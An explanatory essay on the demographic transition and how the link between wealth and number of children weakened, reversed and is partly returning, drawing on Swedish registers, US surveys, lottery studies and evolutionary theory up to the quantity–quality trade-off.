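# The demographic transition and the separation of wealth-seeking from reproductive success

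## What is the demographic transition, and why is it a puzzle for evolutionary theory?

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones that accompanies economic development. Women commonly bore five or more children before the transition and lost some of them, whereas most women after it have one or two children, nearly all of whom survive. Incomes rose many times over in the same period, and people kept pursuing money and status much as their ancestors had.

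The combination is awkward for evolutionary theory. In most of the pre-industrial societies studied by anthropologists and historians, richer and higher-ranking people tended to raise more children, so natural selection could well have favoured the desire for wealth and rank. That desire persists, although much or all of its reproductive benefit has gone. "Decoupling" refers to this weakening, and in places reversal, of the link between gaining resources and leaving descendants.

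### From high rates to low ones

Demographers track the transition with the crude birth rate and the crude death rate, which are the numbers of births and deaths per thousand people in a year. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) fitted the same shape to both rates in each country. In this shape, the rate fluctuates around a high plateau, falls in a straight line, then fluctuates around a low plateau. They chose the start and end years of the fall that best matched the records.

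Death rates usually fall before birth rates, though the method does not require this order. In Great Britain, the fitted death rate starts to fall in 1793 and the fitted birth rate in 1884. During the roughly ninety years between, the birth rate stayed high while the death rate fell, and the population grew fast. As one country after another went through this stage, world population growth rose to a peak of more than 2% a year in the early 1960s. It is now below 1%.

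In France, unusually, births fell more or less alongside deaths. Historians usually date the start of its fertility decline to the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most of Europe. In the rest of Europe the decline mostly began between about 1870 and 1920. Much of Asia and Latin America followed from around 1960. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner date the start to 1956 in Brazil and 1959 in Turkey, and the end in both to about 2010. They date the start in Ethiopia to 1994, and births there are still falling.

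Later transitions have also been faster. Completed fertility declines that began between 1870 and 1900 took about 90 years on average, while those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. These averages make recent declines look faster than they are, since a recent decline can only count as complete if it was quick. But Fernández-Villaverde and Guner also compared the steepness of declines, whether or not they were complete, and found that later ones were steeper.

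In the textbook account, births then settle near deaths and the population stops growing. That last step has not happened as predicted. Describing what happened instead requires a better measure than the crude birth rate, which depends on how many women of childbearing age a country has.

### Total fertility, completed fertility and replacement

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's birth rates for women of each age from 15 to the end of the fertile years. Completed fertility is the number of children a person has actually had by the end of the reproductive years, so it can't be known until then. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, stress that change from one generation to the next depends on completed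 fertility, while the total fertility rate is a snapshot of one year.

When women postpone births, the total fertility rate falls below the number of children they eventually have. Suppose every woman has two children, but each year's mothers are a tenth of a year older than the last year's. Some births move from each year into the next, so the total fertility rate is about 1.8 even though every woman ends up with two children. Births in Canada have been delayed at about that rate. Alberga (2026) reports in *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low* that the average age of Canadian mothers at birth rose from 26.7 in 1976 to 31.9, and that the total fertility rate in 2025 was 1.26. Adjusting for postponement with the same rough arithmetic raises that rate to about 1.4, so delay explains only a small part of the shortfall from two.

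Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a generation of women has just enough daughters to replace itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so a woman needs 2.05 children on average to have one daughter. Because a few girls die before they can become mothers, replacement level in rich countries is about 2.1. For the world as a whole, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner prefer 2.2, because more girls die young in poor countries and the sex ratio at birth varies. Early deaths also explain why high fertility once produced so little population growth. If half of all girls died before motherhood, replacement would take more than four children per woman.

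World fertility has fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25. In an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time. The UN's baseline figure for 2026 is about 2.23, but according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they argue that international statistics lag behind the recent fall. The disagreement is over a few hundredths of a child, and records for much of Africa are too sparse to settle a difference that small.

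National and regional fertility figures are less uncertain. The European Union's rate was 1.34 births per woman in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026). The United States had a rate of 1.57 in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by To Vima. In the same year, the rate was 1.14 in Japan, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*, and 0.87 in Singapore, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Africa is the major exception, with a rate of 4.1 according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*.

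Many of these countries already had below-replacement fertility fifteen years ago, and it kept falling. Between 2010 and 2023, fertility fell from 1.97 to 1.43 births per woman in Sweden, from 1.84 to 1.17 in Chile, from 1.69 to 1.00 in China and from 1.23 to 0.72 in South Korea. South Korea's rate has since risen slightly, to 0.8 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026) and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). It would still have to more than double to reach replacement.

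### What selection favours and what people want

Evolutionary fitness is a long-run genetic contribution to later generations. Researchers usually estimate it by counting surviving children or later descendants, which can mislead. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, point out that a large family now may reduce the number of descendants its members have later, and that in a growing population a well-timed birth can add more to fitness than an additional one.

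Natural selection can continue when fertility is low because it depends on relative fitness, meaning one person's fitness compared with everyone else's. A population that averages 1.3 children can still evolve quickly if some people have three and others none, and if genes partly explain the difference.

Someone who reaches for honey wants something sweet. Selection favoured this liking because it led ancestors to energy-rich food and so, indirectly, to more descendants, but the person need not want either energy or descendants. What a motive aims at is distinct from the effect for which selection favoured it. Writers on evolution have often inferred one from the other. In *Response to Buller*, Hagen concedes to a critic of the field that such inferences "are indeed erroneous" and that some prominent evolutionists have made them.

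People can want money, and not especially want eight children, without contradicting Darwin's theory. The conflict arises only with a theory that predicts what people will do with the money.

### Vining's challenge

Some sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, had made that prediction. Daniel Vining, at the University of Pennsylvania's Population Studies Center, took the field's fundamental postulate to be that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), he argued that people in modern urban societies do not do this. He reviewed the evidence on what he called endowment, a combination of wealth, success and measured aptitudes, and found that people with more of it tended to have fewer children.

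Vining allowed one exception to the inverse relation between endowment and family size. The relation was positive among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. He pointedly added that sociobiologists most often cited these unusual cohorts in support of their postulate. The exception also slightly weakens Vining's case. If the relation could turn positive for twenty-five years in modern, urban societies, then neither modernity nor wealth automatically makes it negative, and any explanation has to cover the baby boom as well as the decades before and after it.

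He reviewed models of the inverse relation by earlier writers, including Jerome Barkow, Nancy Burley and William Irons, and did not think they resolved the difficulty. He proposed that sociobiologists who study modern societies turn to the applied task of measuring the pace and direction of current selection. This led him to discuss IQ, and he judged that environmental change accounted for most of the shifts in its distribution. His commentators raised many objections to this discussion.

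An early objection was that census data might hide a tendency for wealthier men to have more children. Censuses record the births of women, or the children in a household, so they can miss the biological children a man has with a former partner or outside marriage. This gap matters because evolutionary theory predicts that reproductive success varies more among men than among women.

In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Pérusse tried to meet this objection with a better measure of male fertility in a representative sample of men. Status still did not correlate with number of children. It did correlate with how often men had sex, and accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in "potential fertility", the number of conceptions that Pérusse estimated would follow from that frequency. He concluded that status still led to more sex, but that contraception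 and monogamy stopped this from leading to more children. The result fits the idea that motives persist after their old effects disappear. It is weaker evidence that high-status men would have had more children without contraception, because potential fertility is calculated from sexual behaviour, which people might well have changed if sex had carried the same risk of conception as it did for their ancestors.

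Donald Symons, an anthropologist at Santa Barbara, objected to Vining on different grounds in *Reproductive success and adaptation* (1987). His objection rested on a distinction he drew most fully in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990). Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about how natural selection produced it, and whether the trait raises anyone's fitness today is a separate question. On this view, Vining had refuted a postulate that Darwinians had no reason to hold. Vining replied in *Relative fitness is enough* (1987). His case did rest on relative fitness, since he had compared better-endowed people with their contemporaries and did not need to show that anyone fell short of an absolute maximum.

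### The quarrel over counting babies

Symons's distinction became one side's position in a longer dispute. According to Laland (2002), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, Symons brought the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides to Santa Barbara, where they founded a research centre for evolutionary psychology. Evolutionary psychologists complained that their predecessors had neglected psychological mechanisms. They argued that organisms do not and could not have a general mechanism for maximising fitness, only particular mechanisms that respond to particular cues. If the environment changes fast enough, these responses misfire, and a trait that raised fitness in past environments fails to do so in the new one. This is known as mismatch. Evolutionary psychologists therefore thought that researchers could not learn what the mechanisms evolved to do by counting babies in a modern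 city.

On the other side of the debate were human behavioural ecologists, who study how far human behaviour responds to local costs and benefits in ways that raise fitness. They deliberately simplify by assuming that few constraints, genetic or otherwise, keep people from arriving at the fitness-maximising solution. This assumption is called the "phenotypic gambit". Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, say that people may arrive at this solution consciously or unconsciously, so the gambit involves no assumption about what people want. Not everyone who uses the gambit expects it to hold everywhere. Borgerhoff Mulder, in *Responses to Environmental Novelty*, used it to study changes in men's marriage strategies among the Kipsigis of Kenya, but also raised the difficulty that new conditions pose for it.

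The two sides agreed on more than their dispute suggests. Stulp and colleagues, who defend counting offspring, agree that no general fitness-maximising mechanism exists and report that most behavioural ecologists think the same. People do not look five generations ahead, and could not. The remaining dispute was over whether present-day fertility is worth measuring. The behavioural ecologists have the better argument here, because "maladaptive" is a statement about fitness, and a psychologist who calls modern behaviour maladaptive without measuring fitness has assumed the conclusion. A new cue can trigger an old mechanism without harming reproductive success. The anthropologist Paul Turke added that recording where behaviour does and does not raise fitness helps identify the cues people respond to. Symons is still right, however, that counting offspring cannot by itself show what a mechanism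 evolved to do.

Evolutionary psychologists and behavioural ecologists both neglected industrial societies, where the puzzle is greatest. The psychologists thought fertility there was uninformative. According to Stulp and colleagues, the ecologists assumed from the low birth rates that people there were not maximising fitness, and mostly studied small-scale societies instead. Large studies of industrial populations became common only in this century.

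### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Fertility is low in rich societies" can mean at least three things: that fertility is far below the level that would maximise fitness, that richer countries have lower fertility than poorer ones, or that richer people within a country have fewer children than poorer people.

Judging by the averages, fertility is probably far below the level that would maximise fitness. Cully and Shenk give the highest population fertility on record to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect in North America, so conditions on that continent allow far more births than most Canadians or Americans choose to have. But having more children does not always lead to more descendants. If the children of big families fared badly enough, a couple with three could leave more great-grandchildren than a couple with eight. Testing this requires records that span several generations.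 In the Swedish records that Stulp and colleagues describe, limiting fertility did lower long-run fitness.

Richer countries generally have fewer births, as the gap between Africa and Europe shows, but income poorly predicts when a country's fertility will start to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's model predicting the starting year from income alone had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of only 0.08. Adding the extent to which fertility had already begun to fall in other countries raised it to 0.36. Declines that began after 1990 started at about half the average income of those that began between 1960 and 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report that the latest declines have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, which narrows the fertility gap between rich and poor countries.

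Vining's challenge depends on the claim that richer people within a country have fewer children, which comparisons between countries cannot establish. The relevant quantity is the wealth–fertility gradient, or how the number of children changes with income or wealth among people within one population. Inferring it from national averages is an ecological fallacy, one reason why Cully and Shenk distrust pooled data. The invented example below shows how wrong this inference can be. Each country has a poorer and a richer half of equal size.

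| | Poorer half: income | Poorer half: children | Richer half: income | Richer half: children | Average income | Average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $1,000 | 5.0 | $3,000 | 6.0 | $2,000 | 5.5 |
| Country B | $20,000 | 1.4 | $60,000 | 1.8 | $40,000 | 1.6 |

In each country, the richer half has more children than the poorer half. The postulate that Vining attacked would therefore pass his test in both countries, even though Country B, at 1.6 children per person, is on course to shrink. But Country B is twenty times richer than Country A and has fewer than a third as many children per person. A researcher who pooled the four groups would find a correlation of about −0.7 between income and children, and might conclude that wealth depresses fertility.

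## Do richer people have fewer children, and since when?

On average across the pre-industrial societies that researchers have measured, richer men had more children than poorer men. This pattern generally weakened or reversed during the demographic transition, and through most of the twentieth century richer people in industrial countries tended to have smaller families. In several rich countries, richer men now have more children than poorer men again, and the same is increasingly true of women.

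This history depends heavily on how researchers define "richer". They have used cattle, land, televisions, wages, savings and years of schooling, and within one village family size can rise with one of these measures and fall with another.

### Before the transition

The broadest estimate comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which pooled 288 statistical results from 46 studies of foragers, herders, hand-tool gardeners and plough farmers. Status could mean material wealth, political influence, hunting skill, or size and strength. Reproductive success could mean surviving children, births, child deaths, success in finding mates, or the age and productivity of a man's wife.

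The overall correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in reproductive success that status accounted for, which was only about 4%. High-ranking men had higher reproductive success on average, but rank was a poor predictor for any particular man.

That average combines outcomes that matter unequally for fitness. For surviving children alone, the estimate was 0.30 in polygynous societies, where a man can have several wives, and 0.19 in monogamous ones. The kind of status made no significant difference, so wealth was about as strongly correlated with reproductive success as strength, hunting skill or influence. Livelihood also made little difference. The correlation was about 0.18 among both foragers and plough farmers, and 0.29 among herders, though the figure for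 herders rests on only 15 results.

The reproductive advantage of high status came mostly from having more births. Status correlated at about 0.25 with the number of children born, but its correlation with their survival was only 0.08 in polygynous societies and close to zero in monogamous ones. Falling child mortality would therefore have removed little of this advantage, whereas control over births could remove most of it.

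All these results concern men. In a monogamous society, a wife largely shares her husband's gain in number of children. In a polygynous one, a rich man can have far more children than his neighbours while each of his wives has no more than the neighbours' wives do, so the figures for men are weak evidence of whether wealth helped women have more children.

### How the pattern turned

Skirbekk's 2008 review, *Fertility Trends by Social Status*, traced the relation between status and fertility over several centuries and across world regions. As fertility declined, people with high incomes or high-status occupations went from having relatively many children to having as many as others or fewer. Better-educated people, by contrast, have had fewer children for as long as the relation has been recorded, since early in the twentieth century.

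Scheidel, Skirbekk and Kohler (2006), in *From large, wealthy families to childless success?*, estimated the change from more than 300 samples. Before the fertility decline, people of higher status had about 17% more children than people of lower status. After the transition, they had about 30% fewer. These figures probably overstate how much the effect of wealth itself changed, because the samples define status by occupation, education or wealth. Mass schooling is recent, so education is likely to weigh more heavily in the later samples, and it is the only one of the three measures that has always been associated with smaller families. It is safer to say, as Skirbekk does, that the relationship of income and wealth to number of children became negative or neutral.

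Part of the reversal could have arisen because high-status groups across Europe began limiting their families before everyone else. Suppose that rich couples go steadily from six children to two between 1870 and 1910, and poor couples from five to two between 1890 and 1930. The rich have more children in 1870, but by 1900 they have three while the poor still have more than four, and by 1930 the difference has gone. A lag like this makes the gradient negative for a few decades without wealth having any lasting effect on family size. It can't explain why a positive gradient would appear afterwards.

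Sweden shows the change within one European population, although the studies there measured wealth in different ways. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite research that found landowners in the nineteenth-century countryside had more surviving children. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk 2022) reviews later studies. Edin and Hutchinson found that richer households in Stockholm around 1920 had more children than poorer ones, unlike in other rich countries, although fertility was higher still in the poorer countryside. Bernhardt compared married couples by their incomes in the 1960s and found that richer couples had slightly fewer children. Higher income made little difference to whether they had a first child, slightly raised the chance of a second and lowered the chance of more. But the couples with the very highest incomes had large families. The negative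 link between income and fertility thus seems to have been mild in Sweden, and most industrial countries had a clearer one.

### Cattle, televisions and schooling

Populations in the middle of the transition best show which kind of wealth is associated with small families, because old and new kinds exist side by side. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues studied 1,972 women in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland in 2009 and 2010 (*Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, 2015). Most households still did some farming. Completed fertility averaged 3.8 children, while Poland's total fertility rate was 1.38.

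The researchers scored each woman on four measures and compared her scores with her community's average, after adjusting for age and whether she farmed.

| Measure | Main ingredients | Births per standard deviation | Highest scorers compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming wealth | Land, cattle, tractors | 5% more | About 65% more |
| Non-farming wealth | Computer, car, rooms, income | 3% more | About 20% more |
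| Market integration | Household members' jobs and their prestige | 5% fewer | About 24% fewer |
| Educational capital | Schooling of the woman and her parents, parents' paid work | 7% fewer | About 35% fewer |

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The estimate for non-farming wealth is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero. The 65% figure for farming wealth compares extremes about ten standard deviations apart, so it describes the difference between a few very large farms and the smallest ones.

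Among the least educated women, those with more non-farming wealth had more children, while among the most educated, those with more had fewer. This difference was largest in communities where people could still make a living from farming. The effect of education also varied by community, from 20% fewer births for each additional standard deviation of education in one to 13% more in another.

The best-educated quarter of women in these villages had their first child at about 24, much like the others, but stopped having children sooner. They were no richer in possessions. That counts against the idea that they had fewer children in order to get rich, or at least against the idea that this had made them richer.

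Hackman and Hruschka (2020), in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, found something similar on a far larger scale. They used 151 national surveys from 1989 to 2016, with data on 562,324 women aged 40 to 50. The average across surveys was 5.2 children. Such surveys usually rank households by goods that people buy with cash, such as televisions, mobile phones and metal roofs. By that ranking, women in wealthier households have fewer children. But a television is a sign both that a family has money and that it makes its living through wages and markets.

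To separate these, Hackman and Hruschka used a structural equation model, a method for inferring quantities that weren't measured directly from how measured ones vary together. They inferred "economic capacity" from farm wealth and market goods, and "market opportunities" from market goods and education. Women one standard deviation higher in economic capacity had 0.13 more children than their neighbours. Women one standard deviation higher in market opportunities had 0.53 fewer, with a larger gap in towns (0.76) than in the countryside (0.39). Economic capacity had a positive effect in 87% of the surveys, and market opportunities had a negative effect in 99%.

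The two labels are broader than what the scores measure. The economic capacity score depends three times as heavily on land and livestock as on market goods, and the market opportunities score depends mainly on schooling. A plainer reading is that women with more land and animals had slightly more children and women with more schooling had many fewer. Causation could also run the other way in both cases, since a large family can work more land and a girl who becomes pregnant early often has to leave school.

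Even so, in both studies, money went with slightly larger families, while the schooling and jobs through which people increasingly got it went with smaller ones. A single wealth index hides this difference. Alvergne and Lummaa's work in Mongolia, which Hackman and Hruschka cite, shows how this can mislead. Across the whole population, richer Mongolians had fewer children, but within urban and rural subgroups they had more. The arithmetic is the same as for the invented Countries A and B, but within one country.

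### What a mother's pay conceals

A different problem becomes important in rich countries, where nearly everyone lives on wages. Income affects how many children people have, but having children also affects their income.

A researcher could find that higher-earning women have fewer children even if taste alone determined how many children each woman had. If a thousand women could each earn $40,000 a year for forty years, and each child cost its mother two years' pay, the childless women would earn $1.6 million over their lifetimes, the mothers of two $1.44 million and the mothers of four $1.28 million.

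The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) follows 12,686 Americans born between 1957 and 1964, with interviews every year or two since 1979. In 2014, Rosemary Hopcroft used it to compare people's incomes in 2010, when they were between 45 and 53, with the number of children they had ever had. Men with higher incomes had more children, while women with higher incomes had fewer.

Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, objected that income in 2010 can't have caused births decades earlier. They reanalysed the same survey using income at every age and net worth (assets minus debts). They ranked people into fifths against others of the same age and sex, then counted their surviving children at 45 or later. They also analysed white, black and Hispanic respondents separately.

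White, black and Hispanic women with higher typical incomes over their lives had fewer surviving children. Among men, higher income went with more children for white and Hispanic respondents and fewer for black respondents. Higher net worth went with more surviving children for white women and black men, but made no clear difference for white and Hispanic men. So whether richer white American women have fewer or more children depends on whether "richer" refers to income or net worth.

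The timing of income helps to explain the contradiction. Stulp and colleagues tested whether income and net worth one, two and three years before each interview predicted a birth. Among white women, low income in the previous year was associated with having a child, but low income two or three years earlier usually was not, and higher income three years earlier was associated with a greater chance of a first birth. This pattern would be expected if pregnancy and unpaid leave reduced women's pay. Higher net worth in the preceding years was also associated with a greater chance of a first and second child.

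These results make it doubtful that high pay discourages white American women from having children, though they don't rule it out. Women who expect to have a family may choose lower-paid work long before their first pregnancy. A wife's net worth may also partly reflect her husband's earnings, for instance through a jointly owned house. Stulp and colleagues had to leave out partners' incomes because the survey recorded them unevenly.

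The figures for men also miss some children. Women in the survey reported 8% more births than men did, after adjustment for ethnicity, although every child has a father. Some of the missing fathers were probably older men outside the sample, but men also leave out children from earlier relationships or do not know about them. The true gradient for men is more positive than the survey suggests if these unreported children mostly belong to rich men, as Vining's critics supposed, and less positive if they mostly belong to poor men who live apart from them.

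For both sexes, education raises earnings and goes with fewer births, so a comparison that ignores it can make the effect of income on fertility look more negative than it is. Adjusting for education narrows the question to whether the richer of two equally educated people has more children. Stulp and colleagues adjusted for education, religion, region and several other factors, and got very similar results without any of these adjustments. Education therefore does not seem to produce the gradients in this survey.

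Family size varies little, so there is little variation for any measure of wealth to explain. Among white respondents, two-child families were about twice as common as they would have been if everyone had children at random and at the same rate. Childless people and one-child families were rarer than that model predicts, which suggests a strong preference for two children.

The men's result bears on Vining's view that the baby boom was an exception. Nearly all of the NLSY79 respondents' children were born after the boom ended, and the gradient was still positive for white and Hispanic men.

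### Forty years of Swedish tax records

Sweden's registers avoid several of these problems. They identify the father of more than 99% of children and record taxable income for every year since 1968. Kolk used them to study everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970 who had neither emigrated nor died by the end of the study. He added up each person's income from age 20 to as late as 60, so that a few years of low income around a birth would not make someone count as poor.

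Richer men had more children in every cohort. Men in the lowest income brackets averaged fewer than 1.5 children, while men in the higher brackets averaged well over two. The average kept rising even at very high incomes, to about 3.5 among the few men born in 1940 who earned that much and about 2.5 among those born later.

Selection depends on relative differences, and men in the higher brackets had at least a third more children than men at the bottom. Scheidel and colleagues put the difference at 17% for high-status people before the transition. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since narrow income brackets will show bigger gaps than broad social classes. But they don't support the idea that wealth no longer matters to how many children Swedish men have relative to one another.

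Much of the men's gradient comes from childless men, who had the lowest lifetime incomes. Men with two or three children had the highest. Low income may make it harder to find a partner, but something else, such as a serious illness in a man's twenties, could reduce both his income and his chance of marrying. Fatherhood may also raise pay, because fathers work more or because employers favour them. Such shared causes and higher pay for fathers would both make the men's gradient steeper than the effect of money alone, just as career breaks make the women's gradient too negative.

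For women, the relationship between income and number of children changed over time, and it depends on how Kolk measured income. Disposable income is income after tax, including parental-leave pay and child allowances. Among women born in 1940, those with very low disposable incomes had the most children. Among women born in 1960, those with the lowest disposable incomes had the fewest. Fertility in this later group peaked slightly above the middle of the income range and fell a little at higher incomes.

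Higher earnings from work, however, went with fewer children for women born in 1940 and, more weakly, for those born in 1950. The pattern is mixed for women born in 1960 and 1970. In *Income and fertility*, a shorter account of the same research, Kolk says that the relationship between women's labour income and number of children turns positive only for those born in the 1970s.

Disposable income is biased towards a positive link, because child allowances rise with the number of children and normally go to the mother. Earnings are biased towards a negative one, because they leave out parental-leave pay. The true gradient for women probably lies somewhere between the two, and both moved in the same direction. Benefits cannot easily explain why women born in 1970 who had two children by the age of 42 had earned more from work than childless women of the same age, even though the mothers had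 spent more than two years on average out of work. Boschini, Håkanson and colleagues (2011), in *Trading off or having it all?*, had seen signs of this among Swedes born between 1945 and 1962. Careers and families increasingly went together for men, and conflicted less than before for women.

Kolk does not claim that income caused the difference, and he doubts that the pattern for women would hold everywhere. Sweden subsidises childcare and pays most parents on leave 80–90% of their lost earnings. Paid maternity leave is rare in the United States, which is one plausible reason why higher-earning women there still have fewer children.

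### Who becomes a parent

Newer studies have mostly examined the narrower relationship between people's current income and their chance of having a child soon afterwards. If income is measured before conception, the birth itself can't have lowered it.

In *Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility*, Van Wijk (2024) linked births in the Netherlands between 2008 and 2022 to income two years earlier, covering the whole population of childbearing age. He adjusted for age, education, employment and existing children. The table shows how many times more likely the richest fifth were to have a child in a given year than the poorest fifth.

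| | 2008 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, any birth | 1.64 | 1.89 |
| Women, any birth | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Men, first birth | 2.38 | 3.11 |
| Women, first birth | 1.63 | 2.44 |

The gap widened only for first births, because births fell steeply among people with low incomes and less among people with high incomes. Income made a small and stable difference to second births and almost none to later ones. Stulp and colleagues had similarly found that white American men with higher incomes were more likely to have a first and second child but less likely to have a third. Income seems to affect whether people have children more than how many they have.

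Some other countries have seen similar changes. Van Wijk cites Hart's finding that income became a stronger predictor of first births in Norway between 1995 and 2010. He also cites his own earlier study with Billari of seven countries, which found that the link grew more positive for both sexes in Australia, Germany and Britain between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. It grew more positive only for women in Russia, Switzerland and the United States, and did not change for either sex in South Korea.

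Combining work and children may be easier in all of these countries than in southern Europe. Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues (2026), in *Positive effects of his and her income on first births*, therefore chose Italy, where fewer women have jobs and public support for families is limited. They followed taxpayers in Tuscany from 2003 to 2022 (about eight million person-years) and had the incomes of both spouses for 161,948 married couples.

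In Tuscany, couples were more likely to have a first child when the wife's income was high, and the chance rose slightly more steeply with her income than with her husband's. Theories in which couples specialise, with one earning and the other at home, predict the opposite, that a wife's high income will delay or prevent motherhood. When both spouses were in the top third of incomes, a couple had a 19% chance of having a first child in a given year, compared with 12% when both were in the bottom third. When only one spouse earned more, the chance was about 15%, and it made little difference which spouse that was. The pattern also held when the same people were followed as their incomes rose and fell, so stable traits such as family background can't be the whole explanation.

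However, yearly chances of a first birth do not show how many children people eventually have. If poorer couples delay having a child until they can afford one, the yearly figures will show a gap that has closed by the time everyone is 45. Van Wijk says his method cannot separate delay from lasting childlessness, though he thinks some of the delay will lead to fewer children. The Swedish results suggest he is right, since childless people there were still the poorest in late middle age.

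### Money that arrives by chance

None of these comparisons can show that money itself leads to more children. To show that, researchers need to study people who became richer for reasons unrelated to their plans, health or ambition, such as lottery winners.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, linked players of three Swedish lotteries to the national registers. They compared only people whose winnings differed by chance. In a monthly subscription lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same sex and similar age who held the same number of tickets in the same draw but did not win a large prize. In a scratch-card lottery, they compared winners who drew different sums on live television. The prizes totaled nearly $265 million.

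Men had 0.056 more children over the next ten years for each million kronor they won (about $140,000 after tax), which is 13.6% more than they would otherwise have had. The absolute effect is very small. If it grows in proportion to the prize, it would take about $2.5 million to produce one additional child.

The effect on women was also positive but too small to distinguish from zero. Age may partly explain this, since the difference between the sexes was greatest among players over 35, when women's fertility declines faster than men's, and was not significant among younger players.

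Some of the effect on men came through marriage. A prize of a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, an increase of 30%, and the effect came mainly from men with below-median incomes. Winning also seemed to make existing marriages more stable. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that extra time spent married accounts for 20% to 40% of the additional births. This suggests that lack of money is one reason why the childless poor men in Kolk's registers have no families, though illness and temperament may also contribute.

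Cesarini and colleagues also pooled their results with those of earlier lottery studies and found strong evidence that unearned wealth raises both marriage and fertility. The effects were broadly consistent with the differences in marriage and fertility normally seen between people with higher and lower incomes, which suggests that income causes at least part of those differences.

Higher wages bring in more money, but they also raise the income a parent gives up by staying at home with a child. A lottery prize brings in money without this effect. Prizes can therefore raise fertility even if higher wages lower it, especially for whichever parent does most of the childcare. Cesarini and colleagues report that most studies of chance changes in earned income nonetheless find effects in the same direction as theirs.

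Other evidence also suggests, though less clearly, that people have more children when their incomes rise. Kolk cites research from Quebec and Israel in which higher child benefits led to more births, although such benefits make children cheaper as well as parents richer. Births in developed countries also tend to rise in economic booms and fall in recessions.

If extra money slightly raises the number of children people have, rising incomes alone cannot have brought fertility down from five children to two. Something else that came with economic growth must have lowered fertility by more than the extra income raised it.

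### What survives of the three claims

The claim on which Vining built his case, that richer people within a country have fewer children, is not true in general. It described most industrial countries fairly well for much of the twentieth century. More educated people still have fewer children in many places, as do American women who earn more, though much of the pattern in earnings seems to arise because motherhood lowers them. The claim is false for Swedish men in every cohort from 1940 to 1970 and for white and Hispanic men in the United States, and it is becoming false for women in northern Europe.

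Richer countries still have lower fertility than poorer ones in the world as a whole, but this is no longer true among rich countries. Van Wijk cites work by Doepke and colleagues showing that within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the correlation between national income and fertility turned positive in the late 1980s and has stayed positive.

None of this affects the claim that fertility is far below the level that would maximise fitness, because the rich can have more children than the poor even when both have far fewer than they could raise.

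The clearest change is that a whole society's wealth and its births no longer rise together. Swedes born in 1960 were much richer than those born in 1940. Among those born in 1960, men with very high incomes averaged about two and a half children, more than other men their age.

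## How does spending more on each child reduce the number of children?

On a fixed income, parents who spend more on each child can afford fewer children. Economists call this the quantity–quality trade-off, where "quality" means whatever the spending gives a child, such as health, schooling or an inheritance. The trade-off is the leading candidate to explain why fertility fell even though rising incomes pushed it up. But it can't explain the fall alone, because a couple whose income doubles could raise twice as many children while spending the same on each. Something must also have made parents want to spend far more on each child.

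### From nests to households

Ecologists and economists arrived at the idea separately. The ornithologist David Lack asked why birds do not lay more eggs. As Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder recount in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016), earlier naturalists thought that birds laid large clutches where many died, to keep the species going. Lack replied that selection works on individuals and favours the clutch size that leaves the most surviving young, given how much food the parents can find.

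Lack tested his theory by moving hatchlings between nests. If he was right, the birds' own clutch size should produce more surviving young than a larger or smaller one. Some later experiments found this, but in many others the enlarged broods produced more survivors. One reason, seen in kestrels, is that parents with enlarged broods raised more young that season but were more likely to die before they could breed again. Humans also have children over many years, so a theory about a single clutch leaves out many of their reproductive decisions.

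In 1974, Smith and Fretwell described the trade-off in a general model. A parent divides a fixed budget equally among its offspring, and each one's chance of surviving to reproduce rises with its share. According to *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* (Kaplan and Lancaster, 2003), selection should tend to maximise the number that survive to reproduce. The best share is therefore the one that yields the most survivors per unit of budget. It is the same whatever the size of the budget, so a parent with twice the budget should have twice as many offspring and give each the same amount.

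The economist Gary Becker had a similar expectation in 1960. Rich people buy better cars than poor people but not fewer, and he expected them to spend more on each child without having fewer children. Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), in *Fertility Theories*, point out that Becker originally attributed richer people's smaller families to poorer couples' ignorance of contraception, rather than to the trade-off. Among couples in his sample who planned their families, those with higher incomes did have more children.

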